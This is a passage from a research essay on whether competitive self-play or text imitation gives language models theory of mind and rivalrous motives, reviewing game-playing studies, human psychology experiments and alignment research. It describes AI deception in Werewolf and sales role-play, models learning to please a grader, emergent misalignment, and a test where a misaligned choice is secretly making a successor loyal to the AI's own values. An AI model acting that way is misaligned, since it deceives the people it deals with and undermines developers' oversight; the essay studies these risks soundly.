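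Once a player knows what its opponent actually believes, choosing a move is easy. If a seeker expects the model to go left, the seeker will probably look left, so the model should go right. A simple rule can make this choice, and the 54 decisions came from only six recorded matches, in which GPT-5.4's choices could not affect later rounds. Even so, the result shows that GPT-5.4 could act on a belief it was given but was poor at working out that belief from an opponent's behaviour.

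Further training produced a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Training on examples of good replies improved its score against the 2-ToM agent from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A coin toss scores zero, so the model may mainly have become harder to predict. Training it on the probabilities of the opponent's moves made its forecasts accurate, but only when the prompt stated the opponent's type and settings. Without that information, its squared error was more than four times as large. Leaving the information out of half the training examples cut the error by about a third compared with a matched control, but made forecasts for 0-ToM opponents worse.

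### A tournament and a poker table

Xie and colleagues could check beliefs because they had programmed the opponents, but in a tournament between language models, the usual evidence is who wins. In the MindGames competition, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, 944 agents from 76 teams played four games (*MINDGAMES*, 2026).

- **Colonel Blotto:** two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields.
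- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma:** three players talk before each round and then decide privately whether to cooperate.
- **Codenames:** a player gives one-word clues that a teammate has to interpret.
- **Secret Mafia:** a hidden minority tries to avoid detection by the other players.

All four games reward anticipating others, but many agents had trouble following the rules. The most successful systems repeatedly relied on explicit structure that their developers had built around the model, so a high rank partly reflects the developers' engineering. In Secret Mafia, a few models made so many errors that an agent's rank could depend as much on surviving other players' mistakes as on strategy. The rankings for Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma were easier to interpret, but they still measured only how well agents played, not whether they tracked their opponents' beliefs.

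In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) looked for opponent models in what agents wrote. Three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands of Texas hold'em against one another. In half of the 20 sessions, the agents could keep notes in a file between hands. Lin and Hou had a language model grade these notes from level 0, for nothing about particular opponents, to level 5, for considering what an opponent thinks of the agent. Agents with files reached levels 3 to 5. They wrote, for example, that one player folds to aggression late in a hand. Every agent without a file stayed at level 0.

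Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour to emerge, but their scoring method nearly guaranteed the result. They graded agents on their memory files and told the agents without memory not to create any. Such an agent could have modelled its opponents in its private reasoning and still received a zero. The prompt for agents without poker advice also told them to track their opponents, so their notes were not entirely spontaneous.

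The notes were also not very accurate. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4 per cent were right about the direction in which the player differed from the others, a result that chance could explain. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few real differences to find. However, stronger descriptions tended to be of players who differed more from the average.

Agents with memory followed a standard chart for opening hands 67 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those with poker advice but no memory. Memory therefore seems to have changed how they played, and this evidence does not depend on grading the notes. Memory may have helped them exploit their opponents, or led them to act on impressions that were often wrong. The models were not trained during these sessions, so the results show how a text-trained model uses a notebook, not what it can learn from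 competition.

### Rewarding a text-trained model for winning

Other researchers have continued training language models by self-play, which mixes the two routes.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. One model played both sides, and the only reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The opponent improved along with the model, so this training fits the definition of the selection route.

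The clearest gains from self-play were on tasks other than the games. Qwen3-4B's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, although it had trained on no such problems. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7 per cent. Practice against a fixed opponent also helped less than self-play. One model trained this way went from losing every game against a version of Google's Gemini to winning 62.5 per cent, but it improved less on other tasks. Models therefore seem to learn something from adapting opponents that they do not learn from demonstrations or fixed opponents.

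Liu and colleagues identified three skills: working through cases, calculating expected values and recognising patterns. None of these requires attributing a belief to anyone. The researchers did not measure belief tracking, but they did test the model on three new games, including Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to mislead the other. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, in per cent.

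| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
| Instruction-trained model, no self-play | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 |
| Pretrained model after self-play on three games | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 |

Ordinary instruction training, without any opponent, achieved most of the large improvement that the self-play model shows over the pretrained model. A rise from 0.2 to 99.8 per cent at a dice game probably has more to do with following the rules and giving usable answers than with understanding another player. The extra 8.5 points in Truth and Deception are more interesting, though a model could gain them either by weighing evidence better or by reading its opponent better.

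*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCO-PAL, a method that collects thousands of games and scores each move by how often it led to a win from a given position. The model first learns to imitate moves that won more than half the time, then learns to prefer them over moves that did not. This raised Qwen2-7B's average win rate across six games from 32 to 50 per cent against a mixture of random, search-based and language-model opponents.

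Two of the six games, Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, have hidden information, so guessing what the other player knows or intends should matter most in them. Averaging the published win rates by type of game shows where the method helped.

| Training | Four games with everything in view | Two games with hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| No game training | 37 | 23 |
| Imitating every move from games it won | 39 | 52 |
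| SCO-PAL | 50 | 51 |

SCO-PAL's whole advantage over simply imitating won games came from games such as Connect Four, where nothing is hidden and planning ahead is enough to play well. Both methods brought large gains in the games with hidden information, but a player can bluff well without modeling its opponent.

SCO-PAL also raised the average win rate in three unfamiliar games from 65 to 73 per cent. It improved play in Pig and the Prisoner's Dilemma but slightly worsened it in Blind Auction. In all three games, the opponent chose its moves at random, so it had no strategy to anticipate. The main results came from a single round of training on games between the original model and an unchanging copy of itself. These games do not fully meet the definition of the selection route because the opponent did not adapt. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the process with updated versions of the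 model, its performance rose at first and then slipped in the third round.

Conversation is closer to ordinary social life than board games are. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, trained a single model to play every participant. In Sotopia, a set of role-played social situations, the characters often have conflicting goals, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over apples. At the end, GPT-5 scored each participant on criteria such as achieving its goal, being believable and maintaining the relationship, and the total was the reward. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the original when the two conversed. It also improved on five measures outside the reward, including persuasion and seeking compromise.

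GPT-5 also judged these new measures, so the model may partly have learned to write what GPT-5 rates highly. Each participant's score depended on how the other responded, which put some selection pressure on anticipating that response. But the reward also put considerable pressure on the model to produce text the grader would score highly, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The reward in Werewolf, a game much like Secret Mafia, was simpler. Players on the winning side received 1 and the others 0, with a discount for players eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent when the trained model played them. Jiang and colleagues also report that villagers who survived to the end recognised deception in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for those eliminated earlier. This compares different players, not the same model before and after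 training, so it cannot show that training improved the skill. Players who stay in the game longer may also have more chances to recognise deception.

The model learned from human text during its original pretraining, and then from games between human experts before it began self-play in Werewolf. Without the expert games and other safeguards, training failed because the model learned to collect reward while its conversation deteriorated. Some of its social skill may therefore have come from the human games. Jiang and colleagues scored only the model's behaviour, not whether it correctly inferred what the other players believed.

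### Rewarding correct answers instead

A more direct way to teach belief tracking is to reward a model for answering questions about beliefs. Sarangi and Salam (2025) tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right format. They trained it on questions from various combinations of three tests, ExploreToM, FANToM and Hi-ToM, and kept a fourth, OpenToM, for the final evaluation.

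Scores rose sharply on the tests used for training. A model trained on yes-or-no questions from FANToM went from 27 to 91.5 per cent on questions of that kind. But on OpenToM, the trained models did about as well as the untrained model did when it reasoned step by step. They scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, and it scored 59.2 per cent. The gains also did not carry over to another format within FANToM. On questions that asked for a list of everyone who knew something, the best trained model scored 45.9 per cent, compared with 43 per cent before training.

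The Hi-ToM results suggest what the model learned instead. Hi-ToM's stories follow templates in which characters enter rooms, leave and move objects, and the questions cover beliefs up to the fourth order. The researchers trained one model on orders one to three and tested it on all four.

| Order of the question | Before training (per cent) | After training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8 | 73.3 |
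| Second | 48.3 | 77.5 |
| Third | 29.2 | 86.7 |
| Fourth | 34.2 | 94.2 |

The model did best on fourth-order questions, although it had never trained on them. These questions should be the hardest for a model that works through the nested beliefs. Sarangi and Salam attribute the result to statistical patterns in the stories. In the published version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), they add that occasional gains on unfamiliar tests appeared and disappeared unpredictably during training and did not extend to other tests.

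A later study, *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026), had more success by requiring models to state an if-then rule before answering and rewarding correct answers in this format. For the story about Noor and the milk, the rule might be that if she believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. Qwen models trained this way averaged 74.2 per cent on four tests, compared with 67.0 per cent when they reasoned freely and 45.5 per cent without training.

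These models were trained and tested on different questions from the same four sets, so the result does not contradict Sarangi and Salam's failure to find transfer. The reward did not depend on whether the rule was true, but the rules from most of the larger models helped GPT-4o-mini answer the same questions, which suggests that the rules contained useful information. Asking for a rule, without any training, raised the average to 52.4 per cent. The untrained models therefore had some knowledge of both beliefs and actions, and part of their difficulty was connecting a belief to an action.

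### New capacity or better use?

Self-play could improve a model's play in at least two ways. It might create an ability to infer what opponents believe, or it might teach the model to use one it already learned from text. Most of the evidence so far fits the second explanation better. Instruction training without opponents produced most of SPIRAL's improvement in new games. Llama 2 could predict its partner's next move and needed only to act on the prediction. GPT-5.4 chose well once it had the opponent's belief.

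But GPT-5.4 also had trouble inferring that belief from past moves, and better use of existing knowledge may not be enough to fix this. Competition should in principle reward learning to make this inference. Xie and colleagues also ran several exploratory reinforcement learning experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which offer some early evidence. In one, the model earned reward for predicting the opponent's move, naming the best reply and playing it. After 600 updates, it scored above 33 points in both roles against the fixed-rule opponent, but about 1 point or less against the 2-ToM agent. It lost to GPT-5.4 by 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider. A version that repeatedly played against frozen copies of itself also ended up scoring close to zero against the 2-ToM agent.

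Another run rewarded accurate beliefs and forecasts as well as good actions. The model's average score as seeker improved from −13.7 to −4.3 points, but the share of rounds in which it correctly predicted the opponent's move fell from 70 to 60 per cent. Its belief reports had about four times the squared error of a constant guess. These numbers are rough, with only six matches in each role, but they show that a model can play better while its predictions get worse. One possible reason is that a player losing to a good predictor can recover many points just by becoming less predictable.

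SPIRAL, SCO-PAL and *One Model, All Roles* do not show whether self-play teaches a model to infer beliefs or only to use existing knowledge better, because none of them measured beliefs before and after training. Their models were also small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might learn something different from the same games. A better experiment would show a model recorded matches between unfamiliar k-ToM agents before and after self-play, and ask it each time what the agents believe. A second model would play the same number of games against fixed opponents. If self-play improved only the use of existing knowledge, the model's moves should get better while its belief reports stayed about as accurate. If the reports also improved, and by more than in the second model, researchers would still have to check whether the original model could sometimes give the same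 answers over many attempts.

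## Does the ability to read minds bring motives with it?

Competition may teach an agent how to read other minds and what to do with that knowledge. The essay *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* calls training among many agents one of the most dangerous ways to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of what people can do. People deceive, manipulate and seek power, and they plausibly developed many of these traits by competing with each other. A system that learned only to answer questions might not acquire them.

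Spelled out, the argument that the route matters has four steps.

1. Adversarial selection rewards mind reading only when it helps an agent beat others.
2. Training that rewards such uses also strengthens a tendency towards them.
3. Text prediction rewards describing any mind accurately, whatever anyone does with the description.
4. The selected capacity therefore comes with rivalry, and the imitated one does not.

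Rivalry here means a motive to get the better of others, so a program that bluffs only when it plays poker does not have it.

### What the payoffs reward

The first premise is true of two-player poker. One player's winnings are the other's losses, so reading the opponent helps a player only when the opponent loses as a result. Other games in which agents adapt to one another reward different things. In SymmToM, the game about who has heard what, agents earned points for passing on information that others lacked, so an agent could gain by noticing what another didn't know and sharing it.

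The evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman, writing in Nautilus, gives a reason to think that competition matters more. People who cooperate make it easy to guess what they want, while competitors benefit from being unpredictable. But partners can want different things. In the simulated choice between a concert and a football match, selection removed the agents that did not model their partners at all. Even if Fleischman is right that competition did more to develop the ability to read minds, the first premise, that only hostile uses of it bring any benefit, would still be false of selection in general.

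Selection can even favour an agent that values its partners' payoffs, as it did with the Bayesian Reciprocator. By contrast, k-ToM agents defect in a prisoner's dilemma however deeply they reason. The premise holds if "adversarial" means one side's gain is always the other's loss, but the conclusion then applies only to that kind of training, not to the rest of the selection route.

### How far a rewarded habit spreads

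The main objection to the second premise is that a payoff is not a motive. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the measure of success that shapes an agent from the states that the agent then tries to bring about. If an agent stops learning when training ends, the measure no longer shapes it.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning generally will not aim at reward. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens whatever led it to recognise the rubbish and put it away. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but its training has not given it a reason to press the button. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness but did not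 give them the goal of maximising it.

Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red things earns the same reward as one that seeks the goal. When a poker agent wins chips, its opponent always loses chips and often holds a false belief. Training might strengthen a tendency to seek any of these outcomes, or it might strengthen only a set of betting habits.

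All this counts against assuming that a poker agent wants to win. It counts much less against the second premise, which is only that rewarding hostile uses of mind reading makes an agent more inclined to them. On Turner's account, rewarding the robot for putting rubbish away likewise makes it more inclined to do so, and he expects this to show in a broad range of situations. It remains uncertain how far a tendency learned in one game will spread.

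*Multi-agent safety* suggests that whether motives come with the ability to read minds depends on how often those motives were useful. The essay predicts that motivations will persist if they helped in almost every situation during training, and gives gathering resources and building coalitions as examples. A system trained only on poker might compete only when playing poker, because it was never rewarded for anything else. If it were trained on thousands of different competitive games, it might become competitive in general, because having an opponent would be the only thing the games had in common. Variety favours general motives for the same reason that it favours a general understanding of minds, so the varied worlds that Aru and colleagues recommend for developing theory of mind could also encourage rivalry if most of the games in them were contests.

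Turner had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about winning, revenge and reward. Reinforcement learning could strengthen a line of thought about defeating someone that a network with random parameters could not produce.

A more recent essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), gives a different reason why the route matters. It describes reinforcement learning and planning algorithms as searches for any action that achieves a result, so that "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". According to the essay, systems that imitate people are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not. On this account, the danger comes from a powerful search for results, so an agent trained alone would be as likely to become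 ruthless as one trained against rivals. The essay also credits evolution with giving people social instincts that restrain them, so selection can produce concern for others. The essay therefore supports a contrast between reward and imitation better than one between competition and text.

### What a predictor takes from its authors

The third premise is right about how pretraining penalizes errors. A model incurs the same penalty for giving a word too low a probability, whatever the speaker's motives. But the people who wrote the text had motives, which came from evolution and culture. Fleischman thinks that people draw on a manipulative past even when they cooperate. If so, a model that learns to write as people do may pick up rivalry from them. It may pick up kindness the same way. Anyone who expects a model to pick up human restraint through imitation should also expect it to pick up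 some envy and ambition.

A common reply is that a predictor can portray a motive without having it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, and illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object will choose one and stick to it, but a language model usually chooses nothing and produces each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then has the model generate its reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well.

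Shanahan and colleagues think the model treats characters in the same way. Many possible characters fit the start of a conversation, and each reply rules some of them out. They think there is no true self with its own agenda behind these characters. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, similarly compares a model to an accomplished actor who can play a gangster or a charlatan.

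Portraying a liar can take considerable theory of mind. Shanahan and colleagues imagine that someone prompts a model to sell a car for more than it is worth. One buyer knows the mileage but not the age, and another knows the age but not the mileage. To play the part well, the model has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. It would be using what it had inferred each buyer knew, as a crook would, but Shanahan and colleagues would still deny that it literally intended to deceive anyone. They add that an investigator could expose the lies by playing each buyer in a separate conversation.

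But portrayed motives still produce actions. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, and observe that a user who has sent real money to a real bank account will find little consolation in learning that the agent was playing a role. *Foom & Doom 2* calls imitative learning "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A person who watches a swindler learns what swindlers do, and then has to decide whether to do it. If a language model has learned to predict a swindler's next email and someone connects it to an email account, its prediction is sent as an actual email. A text predictor can describe a mind and act like one with the same computation, although the third premise treats these as separate activities.

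### When a portrayal becomes a motive

Berger and Dung (2026) argue in *Mask or Mind?* that portrayed and genuine deception still carry different risks. A model playing a deceptive character will probably stop deceiving if it switches to one with no use for the lie. A portrayed character may also go only as far as such characters usually do in the training text, whereas an agent with a far-reaching goal of its own has a reason to use extreme means. If a model is knowingly writing fiction, the user can end the deception by stepping out of the story.

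The philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for whether a model is only role-playing. If the model never drops a character, and always does what someone with that character's beliefs and desires would do, then calling its behaviour role-play no longer helps to explain or predict anything. The model then has the character's beliefs and desires, at least in the thin sense that attributing them helps make sense of its behaviour. Chalmers calls these quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Some philosophers doubt that even a persistent character has mental states. *Fictionalism about Personas* treats personas as fictional characters that the model generates, and objects that nobody can explain how training would give the model their mental states.

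If "motive" means a stable tendency, we can tell whether a model has one without settling that dispute. A model that behaves like the same honest assistant with everyone has a motive for honesty, even if it learned the role from novels, whereas a model that plays a cheat for one user and a priest for the next has neither character's motives.

The view of a model as a performer with no fixed role fits some models better than others. Shanahan and colleagues were describing models that had only been pretrained, and said it was unclear how later reinforcement learning would affect their account. Anthropic still describes the assistant its users talk to as one of many characters a model can simulate, but the main purpose of post-training is to make that character appear reliably. The more reliably it appears, the less reassuring it is to say that the model is only acting.

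### Psychopathy and reading eyes

Everyone has both an evolutionary history and an upbringing among people who talk, so studying humans doesn't allow a clean comparison of the two routes. It can still show whether the ability to read minds and the motive ever occur separately. Some psychologists have suggested that people must be able to take someone's perspective to feel empathy for them, and that empathy restrains aggression. If so, psychopathy, which involves callousness and a lack of remorse, might come from poor mind reading.

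Richell, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Theory of mind and psychopathy*, tested this with inmates of three institutions in the London area. From a pool of 200 men, they chose 19 who met the criteria for psychopathy on a standard checklist and 18 who scored low on it. The two groups were similar in age and in scores on a reasoning test. Each man looked at photographs of only the area around a person's eyes and chose which of four words, such as "dispirited" or "bored", best described what the person was thinking or feeling. Guessing would earn about 9 points out of 36. The psychopathic men averaged 23.9 and the others 26.3, a difference that chance could explain (*P* = 0.14).

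Richell and colleagues conclude that psychopathic people have no general impairment in theory of mind, but their study was too small to establish that. Its results are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the psychopathic men to a deficit of nearly six points. Eight of the 19 psychopathic men scored no higher than the average for a group of autistic people in earlier research, compared with three of the 18 controls, though this difference was not statistically significant either.

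Nine of the psychopathic men scored at least as well as the average member of the general public, yet they were still callous. Being able to name what someone feels evidently does not guarantee concern for that person. The test covers only part of theory of mind, because it involves no stories or false beliefs, but Richell and colleagues cite earlier work in which psychopathic people also did well at attributing mental states to characters in stories. PsyPost's *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability* describes a later study in which adults who reported more callousness were better at interpreting social situations.

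### Teaching three-year-olds about false beliefs

Researchers can also teach children about minds and see what they do with the knowledge. Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, began with a game of hide and seek. A child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked under whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the sweet only by lying. A child who won ten sweets could keep a favourite sticker. The researchers selected 42 children aged about three who had told the truth in all ten rounds, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*.

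They assigned the children at random to two kinds of training, with six sessions held every other day. One group learned about mental states. In a typical task, a child discovered that a pencil box did not contain pencils, then had to work out what someone else would expect to find inside. The other group practised reasoning about quantities. Afterwards, the first group did better on theory-of-mind tasks and began to lie consistently in the game. The second group lied significantly less, and the difference lasted more than a month.

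The children presumably already wanted stickers during the ten rounds in which they told the truth. The training did not give them that desire, but it seems to have shown them a new way to satisfy it. According to Jefferson Public Radio (2015), young children tell the truth at least partly because they don't realise that other people's beliefs can differ from reality, and not because of an overwhelming wish to be good. Similarly, a weak model that never deceives anyone may lack the skill, and it could start deceiving people as its theory of mind improves, even if its motives stay the same.

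The researchers in Ding's experiment could not tell which part of the training made it work. Six sessions with misleading boxes may also have suggested to the children that trickery was allowed. Outside such training, the connection between understanding false beliefs and lying is less clear. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. The children's understanding of false beliefs did not predict how their lying developed, but their self-control and their understanding of what others want and know did.

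Children also use this understanding to help others. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 109 preschoolers, lying to help someone else win was related to understanding false beliefs. Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) cite research that links theory of mind to helpful behaviour and popularity.

In a 2018 experiment, Ding and others reversed the procedure and found that training children to deceive in the game improved their theory of mind. This is the nearest human parallel to the selection route, since the children improved through practice against an opponent. The second premise also requires that such practice make children more deceitful outside the game.

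Adults' behaviour suggests that the setting matters too. *From Glue to Gasoline* proposes that taking someone's perspective makes partners more helpful but makes competitors more suspicious and more willing to behave unethically. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, people recalled either a competitor or someone they had cooperated with, and later reported how many anagrams they had solved. Those who had taken the other person's perspective were more likely to exaggerate their score if that person was a competitor. Taking someone's perspective can therefore bring out a motive, but in this experiment the effect depended on the relationship people had in mind, not on how they had learned to read minds.

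### Two systems sell a house

Suppose two systems each score 95 per cent on false-belief stories and on the true-belief controls. One learned from novels and the other from two-player poker, and engineers have since given the poker system a way to exchange messages without altering its habits. Each is now acting for the owner of a house, who will accept £300,000 or more. The buyer believes another family is still bidding, but that family withdrew this morning. Both systems infer that she will offer £330,000 if she goes on believing this and £315,000 if she learns the truth, so her false belief is worth £15,000 to the owner.

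Since the two systems have equal test scores, it is plausible that both will identify her mistake, but we can't tell from the scores whether either will correct it, keep quiet or falsely claim there is a third bidder.

The novels used to train the system include sellers who confess and sellers who do not. Its most likely next message tells the buyer the truth if the prompt describes a scrupulous village solicitor, but mentions how keen the other family is if the prompt describes a hustler. Without any description, the system might copy what sellers usually do in fiction, including the dishonesty that competition brings out in people.

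The poker system never earned anything by correcting an opponent's mistake, so it will probably keep quiet if its habits carry over at all. But its training says surprisingly little about its attitude to the buyer. Suppose an agent values an outcome at

*U* = *r*(own) + *c* · *r*(other),

where *r* is a payoff and *c* is how much the agent cares about the other side. In two-player poker, *r*(other) = −*r*(own), so

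*U* = (1 − *c*) · *r*(own).

Here *c* is the weight an agent gives its opponent's payoff relative to its own. A selfish agent has *c* = 0, an agent with *c* = 0.5 values its opponent's payoff half as much as its own, and a rivalrous agent with *c* = −1 cares only about how far ahead it is. The best way to play poker is the same for any *c* below 1, so all three should bluff equally often, and selecting agents by their winnings cannot favor one of these motives over another.

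A house sale can separate them, because both sides can gain from it. Suppose the price is £330,000 and the house is worth £335,000 to the buyer if she moves in during September. Moving in June would save her £15,000 and cost the owner £3,000. The owner could also spend £4,000 to have the garden dug up before September, which would make the house worth £5,000 less to the buyer. The table gives gains in thousands of pounds, and the value each agent would place on the deal if it counted the owner's gain as its own.

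| Deal | Owner's gain | Buyer's gain | Caring (*c* = 0.5) | Selfish (*c* = 0) | Rivalrous (*c* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 30 | 5 | 32.5 | **30** | 25 |
| June | 27 | 20 | **37** | 27 | 7 |
| September, garden dug up | 26 | 0 | 26 | 26 | **26** |

The caring agent chooses June, the selfish one chooses September, and the rivalrous one pays to ruin the garden. All three could have the same poker record and false-belief score. The poker system might also have none of these values, only betting habits that give it no guidance outside poker.

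One sale would not establish either system's motives. An experimenter could repeat the sale with the novel-trained system, using many descriptions of the agent and generating several replies to each description. If the choice changed with the description, the system would be portraying motives on request. If it chose June every time, it would have its own tendency to look after the buyer. With the poker system, the experimenter could vary the bargain, have the system act for the buyer, or give it a partner instead of an opponent. If it still paid to leave the other side worse off, its rivalry would have spread well beyond poker.

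## Motives observed in systems from each route

Each system in the house-sale example had only one kind of training. Most real systems have had several kinds, so it is hard to tell where their motives came from unless researchers change one part of the training and keep the rest the same.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which differed only in what their pretraining text said about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text with most discussion of AI removed, from safety research to science fiction about evil machines. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and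 well in the other's.

The researchers then addressed each model as an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. Tice and colleagues call choices of the second kind misaligned. They wrote the synthetic documents to match about two thirds of the questions and used the rest to check whether any effect would spread. These are the percentages of misaligned choices after pretraining.

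| What the model read about AI | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

A model guessing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 per cent are poor evidence of a motive to misbehave. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which extended to situations they did not cover. A small change in the text can greatly change what a model chooses, so the imitation route does not produce a fixed set of motives.

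All four models then went through identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless in situations that the documents covered, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained only on ordinary text. Their scores on tests of general ability differed by only about 4 points, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

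More surprisingly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI now made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, developers cannot predict a finished model's motives just from how often AI behaves well or badly in its training text.

The models were small, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind. They also measured only choices between two written options. A model that picks the honest option in a quiz might behave differently when it has tools and a long task to finish.

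### Characters learned from text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic describe how text could have this effect. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished model behaves. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

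The idea explains a puzzling result called emergent misalignment. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training may have shifted the Assistant towards malicious characters. The same training does not have this effect when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it on request is not a sign of malice.

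Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Researchers found an internal pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind. The pattern also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern.

If Marks and colleagues are right, how far a rewarded habit spreads depends on what it suggests about someone's character. Bluffing at poker is weak evidence that a person is dishonest elsewhere, while lying to customers is stronger evidence. Rewarding a language model for bluffing in a game should then do less to make it dishonest in general than rewarding it for deceptive sales pitches.

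Marks and colleagues discuss limits of this account. It does not apply to networks that learn chess or Go by reinforcement learning alone, because those networks never learned characters from text. It may also fit language models less well as developers do more post-training, though Marks and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

One of their own experiments is hard to explain if a model's preferences belong only to the Assistant. In the prompt, a user says that a coin toss will decide whether the task is to work out a probability with dice or to help poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result. In 88 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the result that led to the dice task, and in 1 per cent with the other result. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the pretrained model it was built from usually gave the two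 results about equal probability. The finished model was writing the user's words, so a preference that appeared only after post-training also affected text outside the Assistant's replies.

### Similar attention to opponents, different conduct

Language models from different companies can treat their opponents very differently even when the models seem to think about those opponents equally often. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered models from Google and OpenAI in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, alongside ten standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each player earned 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other nothing. All the models received the same prompt, which included an instruction to maximise their total score.

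Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round, and the models knew this probability. When it was 25 per cent, a match lasted four rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, a player could then expect 4 × 3 = 12 points from always cooperating and 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 from always defecting. When it was 75 per cent, a match lasted 1⅓ rounds on average, so the player could expect 4 points from cooperating and about 5.3 from defecting.

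Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to match length as a player who wanted points would, cooperating in 77 per cent of its moves in the longer matches and 2 per cent in the shorter ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 87 per cent of its moves in the longer matches and 96 per cent in the shorter ones. Players with higher scores gained copies from one phase of the tournament to the next. In the short matches, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out.

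The models also had to explain each move. In a sample of these explanations, Gemini referred to its opponent in 77 per cent and GPT-4o mini in 75 per cent. This is a crude measure of theory of mind, because a player can mention its opponent without understanding it. The two language models that graded the explanations also disagreed about whether reacting to past moves counted as modelling an opponent.

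A final tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and usually had longer matches. This is how often each model cooperated, in per cent, depending on what happened in the previous round.

| Model | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99 | 63 | 65 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 47 | 32 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 9 | 16 | 15 |

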